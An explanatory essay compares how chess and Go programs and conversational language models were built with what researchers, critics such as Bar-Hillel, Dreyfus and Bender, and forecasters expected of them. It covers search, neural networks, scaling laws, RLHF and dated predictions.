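# What experts and the public expected of language models, compared with game-playing AI

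## How machines came to play games and to hold conversations

Playing board games and holding conversations are two of the oldest goals of artificial intelligence research, and researchers achieved them at different times and by different methods. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the strongest Go players in 2016. In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that converses on almost any subject, to the public. Researchers, professional forecasters and ordinary people had all formed expectations about such machines beforehand, and understanding those expectations requires knowing what machines could do at the time.

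| Date | Games | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| January 1966 | | ELIZA, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), answers typed sentences by rule |
| February 1996 | Deep Blue loses to the chess champion Garry Kasparov, 4–2 | |
| May 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 | |
| 2011 | | Apple launches Siri, a voice assistant for short requests |
| August 2015 | | Facebook announces M, an assistant for purchases and bookings |
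| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0 | |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, among the best players in the world | Microsoft withdraws its chatbot Tay after 16 hours |
| January 2018 | | Facebook shuts M down |
| May 2020 | | OpenAI describes GPT-3, a large language model |
| November 2022 | Meta presents Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

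Cicero belongs to both histories, since Diplomacy players negotiate with one another in ordinary language.

### Chess: searching the tree of moves

A classical chess program chooses its moves by game-tree search. It lists its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on, forming a tree of possible continuations. No computer can follow that tree to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and gives each position there a numerical score, which is high if the position favours its own side. It then works backwards, choosing the highest-scoring move on its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the lowest-scoring one on theirs. Suppose one move leads to positions worth +3 or −6, depending on the reply, and another leads to positions worth +1 or 0. The program picks the second, because a competent opponent would answer the first with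 the reply worth −6.

The public broadcaster KQED traces this rule, minimax, to John von Neumann in 1928. It finds no general innovation in Deep Blue that improves much on the rule, and attributes the machine's win to the vast number of positions it considered per second. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that it had 480 purpose-built chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match. In three minutes it could examine every line to a depth of about twelve half-moves, six by each side, and it went further along forcing sequences, where one side's threats leave the other few sensible replies.

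Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge as well as speed. It scored each position by adding up values for roughly 8,000 patterns, from a single piece on a single square to compound arrangements such as a rook on a file with no pawn in its way. People chose or tuned most of those values by hand, with advice from grandmasters. After the 1996 defeat, the team judged the search good enough and spent most of the time before the 1997 rematch on the score, adding patterns to fix specific faults in the lost games. They also more than doubled the number of chips, so it is unclear how much of the 1997 result was due to better chess knowledge and how much to more speed. The patterns had no use in any task other than chess.

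### Go: networks that replace the hand-made score

This method was harder to apply to Go, partly because Go has far more possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, against about 250 and 150 for Go. With b legal moves per position and d moves per game, the full tree holds about bᵈ sequences, or roughly 10¹²⁴ for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. Neither tree can be searched in full, so the practical difficulty depends on how fast the tree widens near the top. Six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, chess has about 1.8 billion sequences and Go about 244 trillion. At Deep Blue's match speed, and without the shortcuts that let programs skip lines that cannot affect the choice, the chess search would take 15 seconds and the Go search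 about 22 days.

The other obstacle was scoring a position. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Go has no such simple count in the middle of a game, and researchers believed a good scoring formula was out of reach. A chess programmer could make up for a crude score with a deep search, or for a shallow search with a good score, but a Go programmer had neither. The best programs before AlphaGo therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many fast, partly random games from a given position and counts how often each side wins. This brought them to strong amateur level.

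AlphaGo kept the tree and the sampled games and added neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values that training sets from examples. Its makers first trained a "policy network", which assigns a probability to each legal move, to predict human experts' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the expert's move 57 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for the best earlier system. They then improved a copy of it by self-play, training it on games against earlier versions of itself. Each win or loss shifted the copy's values to favour moves that win games, whether or not a human expert would have chosen them. The copy beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of their games.

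The team took another 30 million positions from these self-play games, one per game, and used them to train a "value network" to predict the winner from the position alone. This provided the method of scoring positions that Go had lacked, without anyone writing it by hand. During a match, the policy network narrows the search, since the program mostly follows moves with a high probability. The program also doesn't need to search to the end of the game, because it uses the value network's prediction, averaged with the result of one quick sampled game, to estimate the outcome.

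AlphaGo's search worked better with the network trained to imitate humans than with the one trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume this was because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and then all five against Fan Hui, while examining thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

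### Conversation before language models

A conversation has no winner, so researchers have had to find another way to judge how well a machine converses. The best-known is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must tell the machine from a human. It goes back to a 1950 article by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Grudin (2023) recalls in *ChatGPT and Chat History* that Turing wrote in 1949 that he saw no reason why computers should not eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms. From 1991 to 2019, an annual contest called the Loebner Prize rewarded the program that came closest to convincing its judges that it was human, so a program could win without passing the test.

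Joseph Weizenbaum had shown much earlier that a simple program could produce a plausible exchange. He developed ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program works in *ELIZA*. It scans the user's sentence for keywords and keeps the one with the highest rank. Each keyword has templates for splitting a sentence into parts, and each template has rules for reassembling them. For "It seems that you hate me", one template finds "you", then any run of words, then "me". The matching rule drops the opening, keeps the middle and prints "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule would work with any other verb in place of "hate". If the sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a generic remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

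Weizenbaum gave his program the part of a psychotherapist because a therapist may pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. The user thus supplies the understanding that the program lacks. The article still caused a sensation.

Half a century later, commercial systems could handle far more subjects but did not converse much better. Siri and its rivals answered questions on many topics, but Grudin puts their typical session at one to three exchanges, and their abilities levelled off after a few years. Sessions with chatbots built for a single task, such as ordering a pizza, ran to three to seven exchanges. Facebook's M had human staff who completed any request that was not routine, and the company hoped to study these exceptions and automate them, but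 there were too many.

At the time of AlphaGo's victories, brief conversations with machines could be useful, but longer ones achieved very little. Cleverbot, an entertainment program, searched a billion stored pairs of human questions and answers for the question closest to the user's sentence, then returned the paired answer. Some people talked to Microsoft's Zo for hours, but it retained nothing about them the next day.

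### Conversation by predicting text

ChatGPT came out of a different line of work, on language models. A language model is a program trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. In training, the model takes in a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal values, called parameters, to make the token that did follow slightly more probable. The trained model can write, answer questions and converse by repeatedly selecting a likely token and adding it to the text.

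*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which was trained to predict the next word on a scale that was new at the time, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of text. About 60 per cent of the text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest from books, the English Wikipedia and a second collection of web pages. Through this training, GPT-3 gained abilities that nobody had trained it for separately. One test asks for the last word of a passage, chosen so that a reader needs the whole preceding paragraph to supply it. GPT-3 got 76 per cent right with no examples to guide it, and 86 per cent when the input also contained a few solved examples. The best earlier system had reached 68 per cent.

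The team trained eight models of different sizes and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as computing power increased. This is the argument for scaling, which means improving a model by making it larger and training it with more data and computing power. Performance on particular tasks improved less smoothly, and even the largest model did poorly on some reading comprehension tests.

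A program that continues web pages is still a poor partner in conversation, since a likely continuation of a question may be another question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, dealt with this in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them (about 13,000 requests in all).
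2. Contractors ranked several answers by the model to the same request, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer (33,000 requests).
3. The language model produced answers to 31,000 further requests, and the training procedure adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

Human evaluators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger. OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT by the same method and added dialogues in which human trainers had written both sides.

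The third step resembles AlphaGo's self-play because both use a score to steer the program towards better moves or answers. But the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas a reward model only estimates what a group of raters would like. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch announcement that this stage of training had no "source of truth", and gave that as one reason why ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but false answers.

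### Order, date and method

An expectation about such machines can be wrong about which milestone comes first, about when it comes, or about the method that achieves it.

Whether machines mastered games or conversation first depends heavily on what counts as conversation. ELIZA came three decades before Deep Blue's victory, if any coherent exchange counts. Fluent talk on any subject came more than six years after machines succeeded at Go.

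Silver and colleagues write that people had believed a win over a professional Go player to be at least a decade away, but whether that belief was wrong depends on when it was held. The three works they cite for it appeared in 2000, 2002 and 2014, and of those years, the belief was mistaken only in 2014.

*The AI Progress Paradox*, on the blog Second Thoughts, recalls an early assumption that a computer would have to master "thinking" before it could play chess. Computers then mastered chess with a technique that had very little to do with general intelligence. Brown and colleagues report a similar case in language. Other researchers had noted in 2020 that doubling model size had gained only 1.5 per cent on the last-word test, and had concluded that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3, ten times the size of the previous record holder, then gained eight points on the same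 test.

A mistake about method can also lead to a mistake about dates. Someone who assumed that a Go program would have to search as Deep Blue did had good mathematical reasons to expect a long wait. But a forecast can also be right about the order of events and wrong about the rest. A forecaster in 2010 who expected victory at Go in 2025 and fluent conversation in 2050, with conversation achieved through hand-written rules about the world, would have been right about the order but wrong about both dates and the method. The later sections therefore assess the evidence on order, date and method separately.

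## Why language was thought harder than games

Unlike chess and Go, conversation has no complete list of legal moves and no definite winner. Critics of artificial intelligence research gave further reasons to expect that machines would take longer to master it. They argued that understanding a sentence takes unlimited knowledge of the world, that nobody can write down which part of that knowledge matters at a given moment, and that success in a miniature world would not carry over to the real one. Two more arguments, about machines that learn, are that conversation has no score to train against and that a machine cannot learn meaning from text alone. These five claims are logically independent, and some have held up much better than others.

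### Unlimited knowledge: the box in the pen

The argument from knowledge comes from machine translation, the first large attempt to process language by computer. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, had worked on the problem at MIT. *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) listed what a good translator of a novel needs, including imagination and some knowledge of the author's background and of the society where the story is set. Six years later, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) claimed that even a nursery story could contain a sentence that a machine could not translate correctly.

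In Bar-Hillel's example, little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, every reader picks the enclosure at once, although the grammar allows both. The reader knows that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen and small enough to fit inside a playpen. No dictionary or translation program of the time contained this fact about objects. Bar-Hillel concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make the choice.

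Bar-Hillel was answering Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they also use their own knowledge. A machine without that knowledge gains nothing from seeing more words, and the neighbouring words can even mislead it. If a rule translates "pen" as the writing instrument whenever "inkstand" is nearby, it gives the right French for "The pen was in the inkstand" but the wrong French for "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure.

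Bar-Hillel's colleagues first proposed putting the missing facts into the machine. He called such a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is endless. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. A machine might one day do the same, but nobody had a serious proposal for making it draw the inferences a person would draw in the same circumstances.

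He did not know how often such sentences occurred in practice, and he was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they occurred sometimes, a machine would need a human editor to match a qualified translator. He also warned against assuming that early progress would continue at the same rate. A program might cut the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, but that would still leave four words with three possible translations each (3⁴ = 81), and resolving those four may take far more effort than the other sixteen did.

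Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary for translation, accepted the main outlines of this critique (Oettinger 1963). It was still a minority view. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that a small but apparently growing group thought machines would never approach qualified translators.

Bar-Hillel limited his pessimism to machines that cannot learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word". He did so in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which the "pen" argument is an appendix. He does not seem to have expected such learning to come from counting words, since the survey has a section on the overestimation of statistics.

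### Relevance: what no list can contain

Even if somebody had written the encyclopedia, a program would still have to find the fact that mattered for the sentence it was processing. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this problem central to his argument in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation. He classed checkers as a "simple formal" activity, and chess and Go as "complex formal" ones, where explicit rules settle everything but there are too many combinations to work through. He placed the use of natural language among the "non-formal" activities, which depend on a context that nobody has made explicit, and he called these totally intractable for digital computers.

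Hubert Dreyfus illustrated the difficulty of deciding which facts are relevant with a bet on a horse race. A bettor normally considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, and if it checked only a fixed list, it would sometimes miss the deciding fact. Chess doesn't have this problem because a small number of concepts determines everything that can affect the result.

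In language, Dreyfus pointed to the phrase "stand near me". It can mean "press up against me" when said to a child in a crowd, or "stand a mile away" when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were made. Telling a program to consult the context does not help, because the context consists of other words and facts whose meaning is also open. If the program has to settle each of them before it can settle any other, the process is circular. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem by making a meaning only as precise as the situation requires.

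Dreyfus foresaw that someone would propose a machine that learns, and he rejected the idea. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a teacher points at a table and says "brown". A child who does not yet speak cannot tell whether the word refers to the table's colour, size, shape or name. The child works it out by sharing some of the teacher's aims and activities, so learning a language seemed to require the abilities that machines lacked.

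Dreyfus was not much more hopeful about chess. He reported that no program could play even amateur chess, and argued that any program which discards part of the tree of possible moves would sometimes discard the winning line. This made him easy to mock when he lost a game to an MIT program in 1967. A rebuttal from MIT the next year, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (Papert, 1968), has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" with a subsection headed "Nor Can Dreyfus".

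The MIT group's constructive answer was to work on the problem of knowledge directly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert held that intelligence depends more on using large amounts of varied procedural knowledge than on a few general principles. On this view, Bar-Hillel's premise is right but does not make the problem unsolvable. A program with complete knowledge of a very small world would be a first step.

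### SHRDLU and the size of the world

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU was the best-known program of that kind. It conversed about a simulated table holding coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and could move objects with a simulated arm. *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) gives a full dialogue and explains how the program produced it. One set of procedures analyses the grammar of a sentence, a second turns phrases into descriptions of objects and actions, and a third looks up facts about the scene and plans the arm's movements. All three work together as the program goes through the sentence.

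The instruction "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can be read in two ways. Either the pyramid is already on the block and should go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid should go onto the block. SHRDLU first parses "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single phrase and searches its record of the scene for such a pyramid. It finds none, so it tries the other reading. SHRDLU thus uses a fact about the world to resolve an ambiguity in the language, just as Bar-Hillel's reader does with the playpen.

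The program could also explain its actions. When Winograd asked why it had moved an object, it traced its goals back to his request. It had moved the object to clear the top of the red cube, so that it could put that cube on a green one and build the stack he had asked for. ELIZA had no such goals behind its replies. Winograd pointed out that a rule that turns "I am very lonely" into "How long have you been very lonely?" also turns "I am therefore I think" into "How long have you been therefore you think".

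SHRDLU did this well because it held a complete record of the colour, shape, size and position of every object. Each word was a small program written for this one table. "Pick up" meant lifting if it applied to a single block, and putting away in the box if it applied to several. "Contain" had one meaning for boxes and another for stacks. Extending the program to a street or an office would have meant adding senses of "pick up" for passengers, parcels, languages and bad habits, and making sure none of them interfered with the rest. If every definition has to be checked against every other, 50 definitions require 1,225 checks and 5,000 require about 12.5 million.

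Winograd defended the restriction because he thought a small subject let him study general questions about how people use language to talk about objects and events. He also wrote that the program did not handle hypothetical statements, accepted only a limited range of new information, and could not discuss what someone had said. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, the program answered that it didn't know, because the scene contained no example.

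In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, Dreyfus (1998) recalled a time when researchers hoped to duplicate human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds, and Marvin Minsky of MIT expected to solve the problem within a generation. The most determined attempt was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to enter common sense into a computer by hand. It did not lead to a program that could converse on whatever subject came up.

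### What a rule misses

Three short exchanges show how the problems of knowledge and relevance appear in ordinary talk.

Understanding language can depend on fine differences of meaning. A novelist asks a friend whether he liked her new book, and he answers, "I liked the first half." He has said nothing against the second half, but she understands that he did not enjoy it, since otherwise he would have said yes. A program like ELIZA would find the keyword "liked" and print something like "What did you like about it?" To infer what the novelist did, it would have to compare his answer with the plain yes he could have given.

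Tone is the attitude that an utterance conveys. Suppose a clerk tells a passenger that the airline has cancelled her flight for the second time, and the passenger says, "Wonderful. I was hoping to see more of this airport." A program that looked up her words in a list of emotions would find only positive ones. A listener recognises the sarcasm because people do not hope to spend longer in airports, so understanding tone requires knowledge of the world, just as the playpen example does. A programmer could write a rule that a cancelled flight turns praise into complaint, but would then need more rules for other situations, such as lost suitcases and cold soup.

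Winograd suggested the rule that a question about something the hearer could do right away may be a request, as in "Can you give me a match?" The rule works when a shopper asks a tall stranger, "Can you reach the top shelf?" But a physiotherapist who asks a patient the same question wants to know about his shoulder, and "Not since the fall" is a complete and helpful answer. A program following the rule would take that answer as a refusal to fetch something. A programmer could easily add an exception for physiotherapists, but the program would then misread a physiotherapist who asks the question while shopping.

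### Moravec's paradox, and Turing's doubt about the order

People produce and understand such exchanges without effort, while most of them find chess hard. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a similar reversal, now known as Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He argued that evolution had refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was so recent that people were still bad at it and therefore easier for machines to match.

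Moravec's paradox gave a good reason not to read a victory at chess as a sign that machines would soon have everyday abilities, but its implications for language were much less clear. If the abilities people find effortless are the hardest for machines, conversation should be very hard, because almost every child learns to talk without lessons. But if difficulty depends on how long ago an ability evolved, language should be easier than walking, since it is far more recent. Moravec's own comparison was with perception and movement, and it included no date for conversation. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, no robot had the dexterity of a toddler, which fits the explanation by age. That is equally consistent with the more mundane explanation that people had put an enormous amount of writing on the internet and very few records of how their fingers move.

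At the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing suggested two starting points for research, one in games and one in language. The first was an abstract activity such as chess. The second was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English, much as one teaches a child. He did not know which was right and recommended trying both.

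Turing had been more doubtful in his 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. He called learning languages the most impressive of the possible fields because it was the most human, but feared that it depended too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. So when he left open in 1950 whether machines should start with chess or language, he had in mind a language machine that could perceive things and learn. Neither Bar-Hillel's translation programs nor SHRDLU worked that way.

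### No score and no simulator

Language is also harder to learn through self-play. Self-play worked for AlphaGo because the rules of Go determine who wins each game. Two copies of a conversational program can talk to each other indefinitely, but there is no rule for deciding which did better, and no simulator can show how a person would have responded to a different sentence. This objection comes from comparing the two tasks, not from a single author, and OpenAI conceded part of it when it admitted that the reward stage of ChatGPT's training had no source of truth.

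An experiment at Facebook showed that a score alone would not be enough to teach a program to talk to people. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to bargain in English over a few items, such as books and hats, which were worth different points to each side, so every conversation had a result. When the team let both programs adjust to each other, however, their wording drifted away from human English, because the score did not reward sentences that a person could follow. The researchers kept one program fixed, as an imitation of human bargainers, and trained only the other. A strange move in Go is good if it wins, but a strange sentence that works only between two machines is useless for talking to people.

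### The octopus on the cable

The obvious alternative is to learn from what people have already written, but Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". By form they mean the marks or sounds themselves. They define meaning as a relation between those forms and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to get done.

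They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting what each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. Small talk goes well, because the other islander reads sense into the replies, as ELIZA's users did. Then she sends instructions for a catapult made from coconuts and asks how well it works. The octopus can say that it is a great idea, but it cannot build the catapult or picture it. Finally, a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, but the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

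This goes further than Bar-Hillel's argument that the necessary facts were too numerous to supply. Bender and Koller hold that no amount of text would help. The natural reply is that the octopus has heard only two people chatting. If it had read everything ever published about bears, it could probably give sound advice without having met one. Bender and Koller can answer that giving sound advice is not the same as understanding. The argument then splits into two claims, one about what such systems can do and one about what their words mean.

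The claim about what language models can do could be tested. In an appendix, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to complete the words "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they suggested that the task was beyond any pure language model. Brown and colleagues had already published their results for GPT-3 when the octopus paper appeared at a conference in July 2020. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in their test right when its input included a few solved examples. This refuted the prediction about sums but did not affect the definition of meaning, since a correct answer cannot show whether a system's words relate to anything outside the text.

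### The reply from scaling

The researchers who scaled up language models used a score that critics who raised the self-play objection had overlooked, rather than answering these arguments one by one. Every written sentence is an exercise with a known answer, because the text shows which token comes next. If the model gave that token a probability p, its error is −ln p, which is 0 for a certain and correct prediction, 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.30 for one tenth. Training reduces the average error over many tokens. Scoring needs no judge, and the web supplies hundreds of billions of exercises.

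Knowledge of the world also helps with these exercises. Both "large" and "small" are grammatical after "The box would not fit in the pen because the pen was too". A model whose parameters reflect the usual sizes of things will give "small" a higher probability, which lowers its error. The model can therefore learn Bar-Hillel's fact about toy boxes without anyone entering it in an encyclopedia.

How far this would go was a question for measurement. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes at OpenAI. They found that, with enough text and training time, the average error L follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

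L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N excludes the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the error by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a reduction of about 16 per cent. By the formula, going from 150 million parameters to 1.5 billion lowers the error from 2.74 to 2.30. That raises the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) from 6.4 to 10 per cent. Halving the error would take a model about 9,000 times larger.

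These gains were small for the amount of computing required, but regular enough that a laboratory could estimate them before paying for them. They could not continue forever, because the formula approaches an error of zero and real text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually. The law also covers only prediction error, not whether a model with a lower error will be better to talk to.

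Google published evidence on that point within days, in January 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described Meena, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on public social media conversations. Human raters judged whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific to what had gone before. If someone says "I love tennis", "That's nice" makes sense but would fit almost anything, while a remark about Roger Federer is specific. The model's conversational score is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

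The Google team compared this score with perplexity, which is e raised to the average error. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Versions of Meena with lower perplexity tended to converse better, and perplexity accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the raters' score (R² = 0.93). The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, scored 72 per cent. Another version, with improved selection of replies, scored 79 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for people and 56 per cent for Cleverbot. The team concluded that a model might match the human score if they could reduce perplexity further.

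Together, the two papers supported a forecast that larger models would predict better and, as a result, converse better. The evidence linking prediction to conversation was the weaker part. All the versions compared belonged to the same family, the conversations were short, and the raters did not judge whether replies were true or tactful. A model could score well with the raters and still miss the sarcasm at the airline desk. But as of January 2020, there was a published counterexample to the belief that conversation offered nothing to optimise.

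### What became of each premise

Bar-Hillel was right that understanding "pen" as "playpen" in "The box was in the pen" takes knowledge of how big things are, but wrong that no imaginable program could have that knowledge. Scaling has produced language models that interpret the sentence without trouble. He made an exception for machines that learn, and it turned out to matter more than his rule, although these models learned from the statistics of text, which he thought his colleagues overrated.

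Language models avoid the problem of relevance that Dreyfus raised. Nobody has ever written the list of what matters in a situation, but the models don't need one, because training sets the values that determine how strongly each earlier word affects the next prediction. Dreyfus was wrong to say that natural language was intractable for digital computers, because neural networks run on digital computers. But his report quotes with approval the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that translation might need a machine that works with patterns and vague similarities, and whose parts do not perform "simple, easily described functions". A neural network fits that description well, except that it is software.

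In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguished two research programmes that had competed since the 1950s: using computers to manipulate symbols that represent the world, and using them to model the brain. Dreyfus's 1965 objections were strongest against the first, and the second produced language models. In a set of lecture slides titled *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) reviews the four fields in which Dreyfus had seen stagnation and judges that neural networks now outperform humans in all but problem solving. The slides summarise a teacher's view and don't report measurements, and whether neural networks outperform humans at translation depends on the text and the translator.

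The doubt about toy worlds proved correct, as no one expanded a program about a table of blocks into a general conversational program. Language models instead began with text on every subject and had no complete record of any scene.

Some researchers, including some who built game-playing programs, still see the lack of a game-like score as an obstacle for language models. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of the field of learning from rewards, accept that imitating human text has produced broad abilities. But they argue that it cannot take a system far beyond what people already know, and that machines must instead learn from the consequences of their own actions, as AlphaGo did. Laboratories have found partial substitutes for a game's result. A computer can check the answer to a mathematical problem or run a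 piece of code, though it has no comparable way to check a letter of condolence. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model (2025) largely on automatic checks of this kind.

Bender repeats the argument about meaning in *The AI Con* (2025), where she and the sociologist Alex Hanna maintain that language models produce text without understanding it. *Computation Chess and Language in Artificial Intelligence*, a forum essay, reaches a related conclusion by contrasting the bounded game of chess with open-ended thought, and treats having a body as a formal condition of intelligence. The original 2020 argument covered systems trained "only on form", but many leading models now also train on images, sound and human ratings. Its defenders therefore have to show either that these additions fail to connect words with the world, or that such a connection is not enough for understanding.

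## Predictions and bets by individual researchers

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus explained why machines would struggle with language, but neither said for how long. Other researchers predicted specific years, and a few bet money. The most famous forecast for chess was decades too early, while several well-known forecasts for Go were years or decades too late. Turing's forecast for conversation was also too early, yet many researchers were astonished when machines became fluent.

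Most of the Go forecasts in the table come from three articles published around the time of AlphaGo's matches. David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, reviewed his own record in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) collects several forecasts by other people. In a 2016 article reprinted by the Deccan Herald, a reporter went back to the astrophysicist Piet Hut, whom the reporter had interviewed for The New York Times in 1997.

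| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer is the world's chess champion | By 1968 | 1997 | 29 years too early |
| David Levy, 1968 | No computer beats Levy in a chess match | Until 1978 | Levy won his bet | None |
| David Levy, 1980s | A computer beats the reigning chess champion in a match | 1997 | 1997 | None |
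| David Levy, after 1994 | A program reaches world-champion level at Go | About 2035 | 2016 | 19 years too late |
| Piet Hut, 1997 | A computer beats humans at Go | About 2097, or later | 2016 | 81 years too late, or more |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, 2011 | A program is better than any human at Go | 2015 | 2016 | 1 year too early |
| Rémi Coulom, 2014 | A program beats a top Go professional without a handicap | About 2024 | 2016 | 8 years too late |
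| Michael Bowling, 2015 | A program is better than any human at Go | By 2020 | 2016 | None |
| Alan Turing, 1950 | A program fools an average questioner at least 30 per cent of the time, after five minutes | About 2000 | By 2024 | Up to 24 years too early |
| Alan Turing, 1952 | A machine stands a chance in the test with no questions barred | 2052 or later | Open | |
| Ray Kurzweil, against Mitchell Kapor, 2002 | A computer passes a Turing test lasting many hours | By the end of 2029 | Open | |

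### Chess, and what it was supposed to prove

Simon and Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, made their forecast in an article on problem solving. They also expected a computer to prove an important new mathematical theorem within the same ten years. They were extrapolating from a program they had recently written that proved theorems in logic. But by the 1968 deadline, the best chess programs were still well below master level, as The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) notes.

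That same year Levy bet John McCarthy and Donald Michie, both leading figures in the field, £500 that he would not lose a chess match to a computer within ten years. The stake was more than half his annual salary. He won, and then won a second bet covering another five years. These bets tested only whether a computer would beat him before a deadline, so winning them did not show that he could predict when one would. In his next forecast, an article titled "When will brute force programs beat Kasparov?", he named 1997, and he was right about both the year and the method. This is Levy's own account of his record, though he is equally frank about his failure at Go.

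Some people thought that a forecast for chess was also a forecast for conversation. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program might someday beat everyone at chess, but only if it had general intelligence and could do more than play chess. Such a program might answer an invitation to play with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

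Hofstadter had a serious reason for the joke. His book describes research by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that chess masters do not look much further ahead than weaker players. Masters see the board as groups of pieces that belong together, and bad moves hardly occur to them. If this kind of perception is part of general intelligence, nobody can build it for chess alone, and a machine that could beat the world champion would also be able to hold a conversation.

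Deep Blue could not talk about poetry or anything else. Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess before the 1997 match. After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in February 1996, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He compared the machine to an aeroplane, which flies without flapping its wings.

The New York Times reporter changed his mind about Go in the same way. In 1997 he wrote that a computer beating a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming "as good as the real thing". By 2016 this seemed less true to him, according to the article in the Deccan Herald. He quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that AlphaGo could not even play a similar game with different rules.

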